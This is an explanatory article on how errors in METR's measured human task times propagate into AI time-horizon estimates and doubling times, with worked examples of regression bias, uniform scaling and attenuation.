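# How errors in human task times affect AI time horizons and doubling times

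## How human task times become a horizon and a doubling time

An AI system's time horizon measures how long a task it can complete, counted in human working time. A system with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The system itself may finish such a task in minutes, since the horizon uses human time to measure how hard the task is. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. Its chart of horizons against release dates is now widely shared as evidence of how fast AI is progressing.

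The best-known number from that chart is the doubling time, which is how long it takes the horizons of leading systems to double. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) calculates it in two steps. It first fits a curve to each system's successes and failures, which gives that system's horizon. It then fits a straight line to the logarithms of all the horizons against release date. Both steps depend on human task times, some measured and some estimated.

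### The tasks and their recorded times

METR's original suite, TH1, has 170 tasks from three sources.

| Group | Tasks in TH1 | Human time | Where the time comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees, timed in a web app |
| HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Contracted professionals, or an estimate |
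| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Fixed by design |

A SWAA task is a single step, such as picking which of four files is most likely to hold a password. HCAST tasks range from looking up a fact on Wikipedia to writing specialised code for graphics processors, and many involve cybersecurity or machine learning. RE-Bench tasks are research engineering problems with no natural finishing point.

METR added SWAA, a set of tasks that take people seconds, so that it could place GPT-2 and GPT-3 on the chart. GPT-3 scores zero on HCAST and RE-Bench, and Kwa and colleagues assumed the same of the weaker GPT-2, which could not run in their test software. With only HCAST and RE-Bench, the trend could start no earlier than 2023. Adding SWAA lowered the shortest human time from a minute to under two seconds.

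A task's *recorded time* is the human time attached to it in the data. For most HCAST tasks, METR hires people with about five years' experience in the relevant field, gives them the same computing environment as the AI systems, and pays bonuses for success and speed. Each timed attempt is a *baseline*. The recorded time is the geometric mean of the times from successful baselines only. If three people succeed in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is the cube root of 30 × 60 × 120, which is 60 minutes (the ordinary mean would be 70). Kwa and colleagues chose the geometric mean because baseline times are roughly log-normal, so taking twice as long as usual is about as common as taking half as long, and because it predicts AI success better than the ordinary mean.

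For the 21 HCAST tasks without a usable baseline, staff supplied a *researcher estimate* based on informal test runs and the times of similar tasks. In RE-Bench, people had eight hours to score as high as they could, so the recorded time is eight hours for everyone. The average score of those who worked between seven and nine hours became the pass mark for AI systems.

All of these numbers are proxies for the *true time*, the typical time that the intended population of skilled people would need, which nobody observes exactly. The true time depends on which population is intended. On its standing results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises thinking of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelance contractor, not for someone who already knows the project.

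### From successes and failures to a horizon

Each system attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits the following formula, separately for each system:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that the system completes the task, t is the task's recorded time, and log is the natural logarithm. The two unknowns are h and β. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The *curve slope*, β, sets how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against log t, p follows an S-shaped *success curve*, falling from near one for very short tasks towards zero for very long ones.

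The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and each task in a family of n gets a weight of 1/√n. A family of four crosswords therefore has a total weight of 4 × 1/2 = 2, the same as two unrelated tasks.

The same two numbers give a horizon for any success rate. For 80%, note that σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is log 4, because 80% means odds of four to one. Setting β × (log h − log t) equal to log 4 and solving for t gives

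80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For a system with h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8, the formula gives a 75% chance of success on a 30-minute task, 50% on a two-hour task and 25% on an eight-hour task. The system's 80% horizon is 120 × (1/4)^1.25, or about 21 minutes. If the curve were a little steeper, with β = 1, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes and the 50% horizon would still be 120 minutes. Kwa and colleagues report 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which by this formula implies a β between about 0.8 and 1.

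Human time is a useful but rough guide to how hard a task is for an AI system, so a 50% success rate can be an average over tasks with very different success rates. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it estimated at about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

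This looseness matters because METR's model sets the difficulty of a task equal to the logarithm of its recorded time. The model borrows from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests, which instead estimates the difficulty of each question from who answered it correctly. Using recorded times lets METR report results in minutes and hours rather than as an abstract ability score, but it also means that the AI results can't correct a bad human time. If a task is recorded as six hours and really takes two, it stays at six hours even if every system passes it easily.

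The choice also makes the model linear, so each doubling of human time has to add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve to convert human time into difficulty for AI. The curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are a factor of ten. Even perfect timings would leave the scale somewhat uneven, so timing errors don't explain every oddity in the horizons.

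On 3 March 2026 METR fixed a mistake in its regularization, a penalty on large values of β that had made every success curve slightly too shallow. The fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent systems by up to 20%, so figures from before and after that date are not comparable. The penalty had tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong systems and lower those of weak systems, and it had generally lowered 80% horizons.

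### From horizons to a doubling time

The second stage is much simpler. Each leading system is now one point, with a release date and a horizon. METR fits a straight line by ordinary least squares, which picks the line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points:

log h = a + b × (release date)

The horizon h doubles each time log h rises by log 2, or 0.693. If log h rises by b per day, the doubling time is 0.693/b days.

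Suppose four systems are released 200 days apart, with horizons of 10, 16, 50 and 80 minutes. The natural logarithms of these horizons are 2.30, 2.77, 3.91 and 4.38. The least-squares slope through them is 0.00369 per day, and dividing 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) by this slope gives a doubling time of 188 days. Using only the first and last systems would give 200 days (three doublings in 600 days), because the two middle systems make the fitted line slightly steeper.

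Kwa and colleagues applied this method to 12 frontier systems released between 2019 and 2025. Their main result was a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days, which means horizons grew about 3.4 times a year. GPT-2 had the shortest horizon, at two seconds, and OpenAI's o3 had the longest, at 110 minutes, nearly twelve doublings higher. The 80% horizons were far shorter but doubled at almost the same pace, every 204 days.

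The 207-day doubling time has since been superseded. In January 2026 METR (2026) replaced the suite with TH1.1, which has 228 tasks: the same 66 from SWAA, 157 from HCAST and five from RE-Bench. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but only five of the 31 have human baselines. METR did not rerun the oldest systems, so it combined their TH1 horizons with the new ones. This gave a doubling time since 2019 of 196 days, the same as for its updated TH1 data. Fits restricted to systems from 2023 or 2024 onwards give shorter doubling times. All of these January figures predate the regularization fix.

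TH1.1 soon lacked tasks long enough to measure the most capable models, and in May METR added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presented METR's next round of capability evaluations. The updated plot adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In TH1.1, at least, METR had timed the longest tasks least often.

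### How one timing error enters both fits

Human time is the horizontal axis of the first fit. If a recorded time is wrong, the task sits too far left or right, and the success curve shifts or changes steepness. The horizon h is a position on that axis, so it is also measured in human time. The second fit uses only horizons and release dates, so it cannot separate an error in h from a real difference in the AI system's ability.

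Independent errors in the quantity on the vertical axis of a regression partly cancel and only make the fitted line less certain. Errors in the AI systems' horizons are not independent, because every system is tested on the same tasks with the same recorded human times. Kwa and colleagues see an advantage in this, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks moves all the horizons in the same direction. They therefore trust the slope of the trend more than the horizon of any single system.

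I think that argument is right for errors that change all the horizons by a similar factor, but a mistimed task may change some horizons by a larger factor than others.

That reasoning holds for errors that change all the horizons by a similar factor, but an error in one task's time may not. Suppose a task is recorded as taking 12 hours but really takes 6. For the two-hour system in the example above, the formula predicts 19% success at 12 hours and 29% at 6, a difference large enough to affect the fitted horizon. For a system with a two-minute horizon and the same curve slope, the predictions are 0.9% and 1.5%, so the error hardly matters. The horizons of strong systems depend more on the times of long tasks, and those of weak systems on the times of short ones. Because the strong systems are mostly the recent ones, an error at one end of the scale can change the slope of the trend.

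An error in the doubling time affects forecasts much more than an error that scales every horizon by the same factor. Kwa and colleagues use the example of OpenAI's o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes and an assumed doubling time of 218 days. A horizon of one working month (167 hours) is about eight doublings away, or 4.8 years. If o1's true horizon were half as long, reaching one month would take one more doubling, or about 0.6 years longer, but if the true doubling time were twice as long, it would take 4.8 years longer.

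The published interval of 166 to 240 days for the doubling time only partly accounts for errors in human task times. The researchers calculated it with a bootstrap, redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random 10,000 times and recalculating the trend each time. A redrawn task keeps its recorded human time, so any error in that time is repeated whenever the task is drawn. METR lists noise in the task lengths as an important source of uncertainty that its current model leaves out. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, also criticizes the calculation for treating each human time as precisely known, even where it comes from a couple of attempts or where no human succeeded.

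## Measuring how wrong the task times are

METR calculated its published interval as if every human time were exact, so the first step in correcting it is to measure the timing errors. There are three kinds, which need to be measured separately because each affects the results differently and requires different data.

### Three parts of the error

Timing errors act as factors: a contractor may take twice as long as a typical skilled person, or half as long. Logarithms turn factors into sums, so the recorded time of a task breaks down as

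log(recorded time) = log(true time) + u + v + e

The constant u is *uniform bias*, which is the same for every task. The term v is *length-dependent bias*, which might be large for five-minute tasks and small for five-hour ones. The remainder, e, is *random error*, which differs unpredictably from task to task and averages zero.

Suppose a task has a true time of 60 minutes and a recorded time of 150, which is too long by a factor of 2.5. Perhaps all recorded times are too long by a factor of 1.5, those for tasks of about an hour by a further factor of 1.25, and this one by another factor of 1.33 because of chance. In natural logs, the three parts add up to the total error: 0.41 + 0.22 + 0.29 = 0.92 = ln 2.5. Other combinations would give the same total, so this task alone isn't enough to recover the three parts.

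Random error is the easiest part to measure, because it shows up as differences between the times several people take on the same task. The true time and any shared bias are the same for all of them, so neither contributes to those differences.

Measuring uniform bias requires times from the people whose speed is meant to set the scale. Kwa and colleagues made one small comparison of this kind, using issues from METR's code repository. On the four issues with times from both groups, contractors took roughly 5 to 18 times as long as the repository's maintainers. One fix, for example, took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. The contractors' times are far too long if the scale is meant to reflect maintainers, but may be about right if it is meant to reflect skilled newcomers.

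Measuring length-dependent bias requires trustworthy times for both short and long tasks. Kwa and colleagues checked six tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues that annotators had sorted into time bands. Four tasks from the "under 15 minutes" band took contractors 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Their geometric mean is 33 minutes, but the researchers had assigned the band 3.9 minutes. Two tasks from the "1 to 4 hours" band averaged 132 minutes, against an assigned 120. The assigned times were therefore about eight times too short for the easy tasks and nearly right for the longer ones. Six tasks are too few for a reliable correction, but the gap for the easy tasks is hard to explain by chance alone.

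### How METR measured the random error

In March 2026 METR estimated the random error from its own data. It modeled each baseline as the true time multiplied by log-normal noise, with the same spread for every task. Only tasks with at least two successful baselines help to measure that spread, because the estimate depends on differences between times for the same task.

In the earlier example, three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes. The natural logs of their times are 3.40, 4.09 and 4.79, which average 4.09. The deviations from that average are −0.69, 0 and 0.69, and their squares add up to 0.96. Dividing by two (one less than the number of people, because the average came from the same three times) and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.69.

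METR found a standard deviation of 0.78 across its tasks, on a natural-log scale. A baseline one standard deviation from the true time is therefore wrong by a factor of about 2.2 (e^0.78). METR judged that the log-normal model fitted reasonably well, and saw no clear sign that the spread varied between tasks.

To measure the error in researcher estimates, METR used tasks that had both an estimate and successful baselines. Staff had made the estimates before the baselines existed, so the baselines could not have influenced them. Treating the baselines as the true times, METR found that the errors had a standard deviation of 1.05 in natural log units, or a factor of 2.9.

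METR also put these results in plainer terms: 80% of baselines fall within about 3 times the true time, and 80% of estimates within 4 times. The two sets of figures agree. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the centre, so the ranges should be

- for one baseline, e^(1.28 × 0.78) = 2.7
- for an estimate, e^(1.28 × 1.05) = 3.8

A recorded time is usually the geometric mean of several baselines, which makes it more precise than a single baseline. The log of a geometric mean is the mean of the logs, so averaging n baselines with independent errors divides the standard deviation of the log error by √n. With three baselines, it falls from 0.78 to 0.78/√3 = 0.45. The table applies this to a task with a true time of four hours.

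| Source of the recorded time | Standard deviation (log units) | 80% fall within a factor of | 80% range for a true time of 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 | 1 h 28 min to 10 h 52 min |
| Three baselines | 0.45 | 1.8 | 2 h 15 min to 7 h 7 min |
| Five baselines | 0.35 | 1.6 | 2 h 33 min to 6 h 15 min |
| Researcher estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 | 1 h 2 min to 15 h 22 min |

Even one baseline is better than an estimate. The benefit of adding more shrinks quickly, so going from one baseline to three narrows the range far more than going from three to five.

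A separate METR figure is consistent with the 0.78. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) reported that using the ordinary mean instead of the geometric mean makes task times about 25% longer. If times are log-normal, the ordinary mean of n baselines should exceed the geometric mean by a factor of about e^((0.78²/2) × (1 − 1/n)). The 2025 data had 286 successful baselines for about 82 HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, or about 3.5 per task. With n = 3.5, the formula gives 1.24, or 24% longer, which is very close to METR's figure. Both numbers come from METR's baselines, so the agreement confirms the arithmetic and the log-normal shape but adds no data from new people.

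The 1.05 is less certain, because the baselines treated as the true times contain errors too, and METR does not say whether it subtracted them. If it did not, and a typical task in the comparison had three baselines, the error from the estimates alone would be √(1.05² − 0.45²), or about 0.95. That is still clearly larger than the error of a single baseline.

METR needed both figures for SIMEX, a procedure that adds known amounts of extra noise to the task times and extrapolates back to zero noise. For this procedure, METR assumed the SWAA task times had no error, because staff had timed those tasks differently and the tasks barely affected the results of interest. But SWAA times vary between people, and METR timed each task only three or four times.

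### Which tasks carry which error

The larger error matters more when more tasks rely on estimates, and the number that do has grown. For TH1, Kwa and colleagues report baselines for 148 of 169 tasks (they count 170 elsewhere) and estimates for the other 21. For TH1.1, Nguyen and Fithian report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 29% of tasks, or about 66 of 228, have an expert's estimate. The figures for long tasks come from METR's release notes for TH1.1.

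| | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an estimated time | 21 of 169 (12%) | about 66 of 228 (29%) |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Long tasks with human baselines | 6 (43%) | 5 (16%) |

The harder tasks in TH1.1 rely on estimates more than the overall share of 29% suggests. All 66 SWAA tasks have baselines, so about 41% of the remaining 162 tasks have estimated times. Among tasks of eight hours or more, 84% do. If the 1.05 figure holds for the 26 long tasks with estimated times, about five of them have recorded times wrong by a factor of 3.8 or more.

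The five long tasks with baselines may not be much better. METR does not identify them, but they are probably the RE-Bench tasks. TH1.1 contains exactly five of those, and METR paid its HCAST contractors for at most eight hours per task, so a longer measured time would be hard to obtain on an HCAST task. RE-Bench fixes the time at eight hours, so any error lies in the pass mark. Participants could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores, so someone without those tools might need more than eight hours to reach the same mark.

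Shorter tasks are measured better, though most have only a few baselines. Nguyen and Fithian say a task typically has about four human attempts, counting failures. In the 2025 data, about half of the attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded. If the same holds for TH1.1, a typical measured task has two successful baselines and an error of 0.78/√2 = 0.55. Its recorded time then has an 80% chance of being within a factor of two of the true time.

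These counts describe the suite as of January 2026, before METR added longer tasks in its November update.

### What the comparisons miss

The 0.78 measures how much contractors differ from each other, so it would stay the same if all of them took 1.5 times as long as the intended population. A hundred baselines per task would cut the random error to 0.078, or a factor of 1.1 for the 80% range, but every recorded time would still be too long by a factor of 1.5.

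METR does expect some shared error. It warns on its results page that the recorded times probably overestimate how long an expert would take, because the contractors know less about the task than someone doing similar work in their own job. Counting only successful attempts, on the other hand, probably lowers the recorded times. The 0.78 doesn't reflect either effect.

The √n rule also assumes that errors are independent, which may not hold when the same people work on many tasks. If one unusually fast security specialist supplies most of the baselines for a group of cybersecurity tasks, all of those tasks will look too short, and having more of them won't average the error away. METR tries to match contractors to suitable tasks, which could make the problem worse. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger contractors may have been given the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times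 of hard tasks too short compared with those of easy ones. He could not test this and asked METR for the data.

Estimates are hardest to check for tasks that nobody completed. METR could compare an estimate with a baseline only if at least one person had succeeded at the task, and people are more likely to succeed at tasks that turn out to be short. Suppose staff estimate that a task takes four hours. If it really takes one hour, it will probably get a successful baseline, which shows that the estimate was too high. If it really takes 16 hours, contractors working for up to eight hours will probably fail, so the task keeps its four-hour estimate and METR can't compare that estimate with a baseline.

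A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose many tasks are estimated at four hours, and their true times are log-normal around four hours with a standard deviation of 1.05. About a quarter of them take more than eight hours, over twice their estimate. If nobody finishes those tasks but someone finishes each of the others, the comparison includes only the other three quarters. Among these, the standard deviation is 0.76, so the estimates look about as precise as single baselines. They also look 1.6 times too long on average, although staff had no such bias.

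The real cutoff is much less sharp. People sometimes fail short tasks, and some tasks have no baseline only because METR never asked anyone to try them, which doesn't suggest that their estimates are worse. But Kwa and colleagues found that people often succeed on fewer than half of their attempts at the longer tasks, so the problem should be greatest there. Staff also base their estimates partly on similar tasks with measured times, and almost no tasks above eight hours have them. For the longest tasks, the true error could easily be larger than 1.05.

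## When every task time is off by the same factor

If every task time METR recorded were twice the true time, all the published horizons would be twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time would still be correct. Uniform bias is the only timing error whose effect on the trend can be worked out by algebra alone.

### Why the doubling time stays the same

Write c for the factor, so that a task with a true time of t has a recorded time of ct. Suppose that a fit to the true times would give a system a horizon h and a curve slope β. With the recorded times and a horizon of ch, the expression inside METR's formula becomes

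β × (log(ch) − log(ct)) = β × (log c + log h − log c − log t) = β × (log h − log t)

The two log c terms cancel, so (ch, β) predicts the same success probability for every task on the recorded times as (h, β) does on the true times. The system's passes and failures are also the same, so the two pairs fit equally well, each on its own set of times. This holds for every pair, so if (h, β) is the best fit on the true times, (ch, β) is the best fit on the recorded times. The horizon is multiplied by c, and the slope stays the same.

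In the earlier example, where h = 120 minutes and β = 0.8, a c of 1.5 raises the system's 50% horizon from 120 to 180 minutes and its 80% horizon from 21 to 32 minutes. The system still has a 75% chance of success on a task recorded at 45 minutes instead of 30.

The weights for task families depend only on how many tasks each family has, so they don't affect the proof. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the penalty METR corrected in March 2026 applied only to β, so it wouldn't affect the proof either. The proof also works for any other success curve that depends only on the ratio of task time to horizon.

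In the second fit, log(ch) = log h + log c, so every point on the chart moves up by the same distance. The line moves up with them and keeps its slope. Every bootstrap line also keeps its slope, so the interval of 166 to 240 days would be the same for any c. The AI results can't reveal a uniform bias, so finding one requires timings from other people.

### Which horizon errors change the trend

The same reasoning gives a rule for horizon errors of any kind. Let d be the error in a system's log horizon, so that fitted log h = true log h + d. The least-squares slope is the covariance of release date with log horizon, divided by the variance of release date. Covariances add, so

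error in trend slope = cov(release date, d) / var(release date)

Sørensen (2025), in *Bias of the OLS estimator when the regressor is measured with error*, derives the same expression for regressions in general. This expression is also the slope of a line fitted to the errors plotted against release date. A constant d has zero covariance with release date, so c drops out.

The table applies three sets of errors to the four invented systems from the first section. Horizons are in minutes.

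| Release day | True horizon | All doubled | Error grows with date | First and last doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 (× 1) | 20 |
| 200 | 16 | 32 | 20 (× 1.25) | 16 |
| 400 | 50 | 100 | 80 (× 1.6) | 50 |
| 600 | 80 | 160 | 160 (× 2) | 160 |
| **Doubling time** | **188 days** | **188 days** | **143 days** | **188 days** |

When the error grows with date, the values of d are 0, 0.22, 0.47 and 0.69. Their covariance with release date is 58.2 and the variance of release date is 50,000, so the estimated slope is too high by 0.00116 per day. The true slope is 0.00369, so the estimated slope is 0.00485 and the estimated doubling time is 0.693/0.00485, or 143 days. If the factors were reversed, with the oldest system off by a factor of two and the newest correct, the estimated doubling time would be 274 days.

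The errors in the last column are far from uniform, but the doubling time is still right because they don't rise or fall with date. They do scatter the points more widely around the line. According to an Oxford University Press study guide to econometrics, if errors in the quantity on the vertical axis are unrelated to the quantity on the horizontal axis, they leave the slope unbiased but increase its standard error.

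When METR changed its task suite, the changes in models' horizons were correlated with release date. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizons of two GPT-4 versions from 2023 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Across the seven systems for which METR lists horizons on both suites, a line fitted to the changes in log horizon rises by 0.00104 per day, which shortens their doubling time from about 174 days to 138. METR's own estimate of the doubling time since 2023, fitted to slightly different sets of systems, fell from 165 days to 131.

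Most of that change comes from the two GPT-4 versions, because they are much older than the other five. METR attributes the changes in horizons mainly to the different tasks and to random variation between runs, so this isn't a measurement of timing error. But the covariance rule applies regardless of why the horizons changed, and here it accounts for the doubling time being about a fifth shorter.

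### What a constant factor does change

A constant factor makes every individual horizon wrong, and with it any forecast of when AI systems will reach a given horizon. If the doubling time is D, a system with horizon h is D × log₂(H/h) away from a target H. If h is really c times shorter than it looks, the wait grows by

D × log₂(c)

In the earlier o1 example, where D is 218 days, halving the horizon therefore adds only one doubling (0.6 years), while doubling D makes each of the eight doublings take twice as long.

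The next table gives the extra wait for larger factors. It uses two doubling times, the 218 days from that example and the 89 days that METR found on TH1.1 for systems released since 2024.

| Recorded times too long by | Extra doublings | Delay at 218 days | Delay at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.32 | 70 days | 29 days |
| 2 | 1 | 218 days | 89 days |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.4 years | 0.6 years |
| 10 | 3.3 | 2.0 years | 0.8 years |
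| 18 | 4.2 | 2.5 years | 1.0 years |

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the post that announced the measure, says a tenfold error in the absolute measurements would change arrival times by only around two years, which matches the row for a factor of 10. The size of the change depends on the pace of doubling. The post puts the trend at one to four doublings a year, and at one doubling a year the same error would change arrival times by 3.3 years.

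Kwa and colleagues make a stronger claim, that in under a decade AI systems will be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks, even with an error of a factor of 10. At the published doubling time of 207 days, going from o3's measured horizon of 110 minutes to a 40-hour work week would take 4.4 doublings, or 2.5 years. If o3's true horizon were 11 minutes, it would take 4.4 years. For it to take more than ten years, the doubling time would also have to exceed 470 days, more than twice the published value. So the claim holds under a constant error of this size, but it still depends on the trend continuing.

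An error by the same factor in every task time matters more for estimates of what AI systems can do now than for estimates of doubling times, because a system with a true horizon of 11 minutes is much less capable than one with a horizon of 110 minutes.

Horizons do differ this much between some kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a web browser, are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, but grow at similar rates. If both double every four months, computer use is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind, or roughly 21 to 27 months. This gap reflects what the systems can do rather than how anyone timed the tasks, but the lag is calculated the same way.

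All these delays apply only if the target is in true time. If contractors take twice as long as the intended population, and the target is 167 hours of a contractor's work, the factor of two cancels and the date for reaching the target doesn't change.

### Choices that act almost like a constant factor

The most obvious source of such an error is the choice of people to time. It isn't clear whether METR's contractors make the recorded times too long or too short. Their lack of context makes the times longer, but Kwa and colleagues think they are much more skilled than the average software engineer, which makes the times shorter. METR adds, in its note on the limits of time horizons, that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster still.

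METR's own repository maintainers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors, which shows how large the factor could be. At 218 days per doubling, a factor of that size would delay the date AI reaches any target set in maintainers' hours by 1.4 to 2.5 years. That probably overstates the problem for METR's suite, whose tasks need little prior context. The spread from 5 to 18 also shows that the factor varies from task to task. By the covariance rule, this variation biases the trend only if it is correlated with release date, as it would be if contractors were especially slow on short tasks or on long ones.

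The choice of average is a cleaner case, because the log-normal model predicts the factor. Let s be the standard deviation of a single baseline's log error, which METR put at 0.78, and let t be the typical time. The mean of a log-normal variable is above its median, because a few very slow attempts pull it up, and the expected time of one baseline is t × e^(s²/2). Averaging n baselines in the ordinary way doesn't change that expected value. For the geometric mean, the log error has a standard deviation of only s/√n, so the expected value is t × e^(s²/(2n)). Dividing the first by the second gives the formula used earlier to check the 0.78:

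arithmetic mean / geometric mean = e^((s²/2) × (1 − 1/n))

With s = 0.78, s²/2 is 0.304, and the ratio is

- for n = 3, e^(0.304 × 2/3) = e^0.203 = 1.22
- for n = 4, e^(0.304 × 3/4) = e^0.228 = 1.26

If every task had three or four baselines, switching to arithmetic means would lengthen all the horizons by about a quarter and leave the doubling time almost unchanged. At 218 days per doubling, forecasts would move by about ten weeks.

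The geometric mean is a better guide than the arithmetic mean to how long a typical skilled person takes. But an employer estimating the total cost of having people do many such tasks should use the arithmetic mean, because slow attempts cost money too.

### When the factor differs between tasks

The two averages are identical for a task with a single baseline, and most of the longest tasks in TH1.1 have only a researcher estimate, which involves no averaging. Switching to arithmetic means would therefore lengthen most of the shorter tasks by about a quarter and leave most of the longest ones unchanged. The horizons of weak systems would rise more than those of strong ones, and the trend would flatten slightly. The horizon doubles 6.5 times between the older GPT-4 version, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, at 320 minutes. If the first horizon rose by a quarter and the second did not change,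 the number of doublings would fall by 0.32, and the doubling time between those two systems would lengthen by about 5%.

An error factor that applies to only one group of tasks can also change the doubling time. Suppose the SWAA times, which METR's staff supplied, are correct, but the recorded times for all longer tasks are twice the true times. GPT-2's horizon, which depends on SWAA, would stay at two seconds, but o3's would be 55 minutes instead of 110. The two horizons would be 10.7 doublings apart instead of 11.7, so each doubling would take about 9% longer. A trend fitted only to systems released since 2023 should change much less, because most of their horizons lie well inside the range that HCAST covers.

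An error confined to SWAA would mainly affect the oldest systems. METR argues in the same note that the slope would be much the same whether GPT-2's horizon was 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. The covariance rule allows a rough check. For twelve leading systems from GPT-2 to o3, the doubling time is 207 days if GPT-2's horizon is 2 seconds, about 186 days if it is 0.5 seconds, and about 214 days if it is 3 seconds. The last two values are well within the published interval, so METR's argument holds. But they differ by 15%, which is a lot for one system to cause. GPT-2 has this much effect because it came out more than four years before the group's average release date.

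The proof also fails because METR fixed the RE-Bench times at eight hours. Suppose METR replaced its contractors with people who work twice as fast. The measured HCAST times would halve, but the RE-Bench times would stay at eight hours. The RE-Bench pass mark would rise instead, since faster people achieve higher scores in the same time. An HCAST task and a RE-Bench task that both started at eight hours would now differ by a factor of two, and some AI attempts that used to pass RE-Bench would fail. The proof requires every task time to change by the same factor and every pass or failure to stay the same, and neither condition would hold.

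Only five of TH1.1's 228 tasks come from RE-Bench, but they can greatly affect the measured horizons of the strongest systems. When METR left out the 34 public tasks, including all five from RE-Bench, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR attributed almost all of the drop to RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. For most other systems, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10%.

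## What random error does to the success curve and the horizon

Random errors in the task times make every success curve too flat and push the horizons of strong and weak systems further apart. About as many tasks look too short as too long, but the errors don't cancel in the first fit because task time is on the horizontal axis.

### A spring and a bad scale

Suppose a spring stretches by exactly 1 cm per kilogram, and someone hangs four objects from it in turn. Two weigh 1 kg and two weigh 3 kg, so the stretches are 1, 1, 3 and 3 cm. The ruler is perfect, but the scale is always off by 1 kg. In each pair, it reads too low for one object and too high for the other, so its readings are 0, 2, 2 and 4 kg.

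The slope of the least-squares line through the four points is the covariance of reading and stretch divided by the variance of the readings. The readings average 2 kg and the stretches average 2 cm. The products of their deviations from these averages add up to (−2)(−1) + 0 + 0 + (2)(1) = 4, and the squared deviations of the readings add up to 4 + 0 + 0 + 4 = 8. The slope is 4/8 = 0.5 cm per kilogram, half the true value, even though the errors average zero. Statisticians call this flattening *attenuation*.

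Errors in the weights spread the readings out but don't make reading and stretch vary together any more than before. The covariance stays the same and the variance grows, so the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by

λ = V_true / (V_true + V_error)

where V_true is the variance of the true values and V_error is the variance of the errors. This is the *reliability ratio*, which lies between 0 and 1. For the spring both variances are 1, so λ is one half. Carroll and Ruppert (2002), in a course on measurement error, derive the formula and illustrate it with 50 simulated points that have the same λ.

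The flattened line also gives wrong answers when someone reads it backwards to estimate weight from stretch. A 3 kg weight stretches the spring by 3 cm, but on the fitted line a 3 cm stretch corresponds to 4 kg, and a 1 cm stretch to 0 kg instead of 1 kg. Only a 2 cm stretch gives the right weight, because the line still passes through the average point. Every other estimate is too far from the average by a factor of 1/λ, which is 2 here. METR also reads its success curves backwards when it starts from a success rate of 50% and looks up the task time.

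### From a line to a success curve

The same calculation works for success curves if the log times are normally distributed. Let x be a task's true log time and w = x + e its recorded log time, where the random error e is independent of x. The true log times have mean μ and variance V_true. In place of METR's logistic curve, take the *probit* curve

p = Φ(b × (log h − x))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, with Φ(0) = 0.5 and Φ(0.84) = 0.8. The two curves are nearly the same when b is about β/1.7, but the probit is easier to combine with normal errors.

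The fit uses w, so the aim is to find the success probability for tasks with a given recorded time. This takes three steps.

1. Tasks with recorded log time w have true log times that average μ + λ(w − μ). The recorded time is only partly reliable, so the best guess lies between it and the suite's mean.
2. The true log times still scatter around that average, with variance λ × V_error.
3. A probit curve describes a system whose performance varies by a normal amount with variance 1 from attempt to attempt. The leftover scatter in x, multiplied by b, adds b²λV_error to that variance.

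Putting these together gives

p = Φ( b × (log h − μ − λ(w − μ)) / √(1 + b²λV_error) )

*Estimation in Binary Choice Models with Measurement Errors* (Edgerton and Jochumzen, 2003) uses the same conditional mean and variance to build a corrected probit estimator. The result is another probit curve, with two changes.

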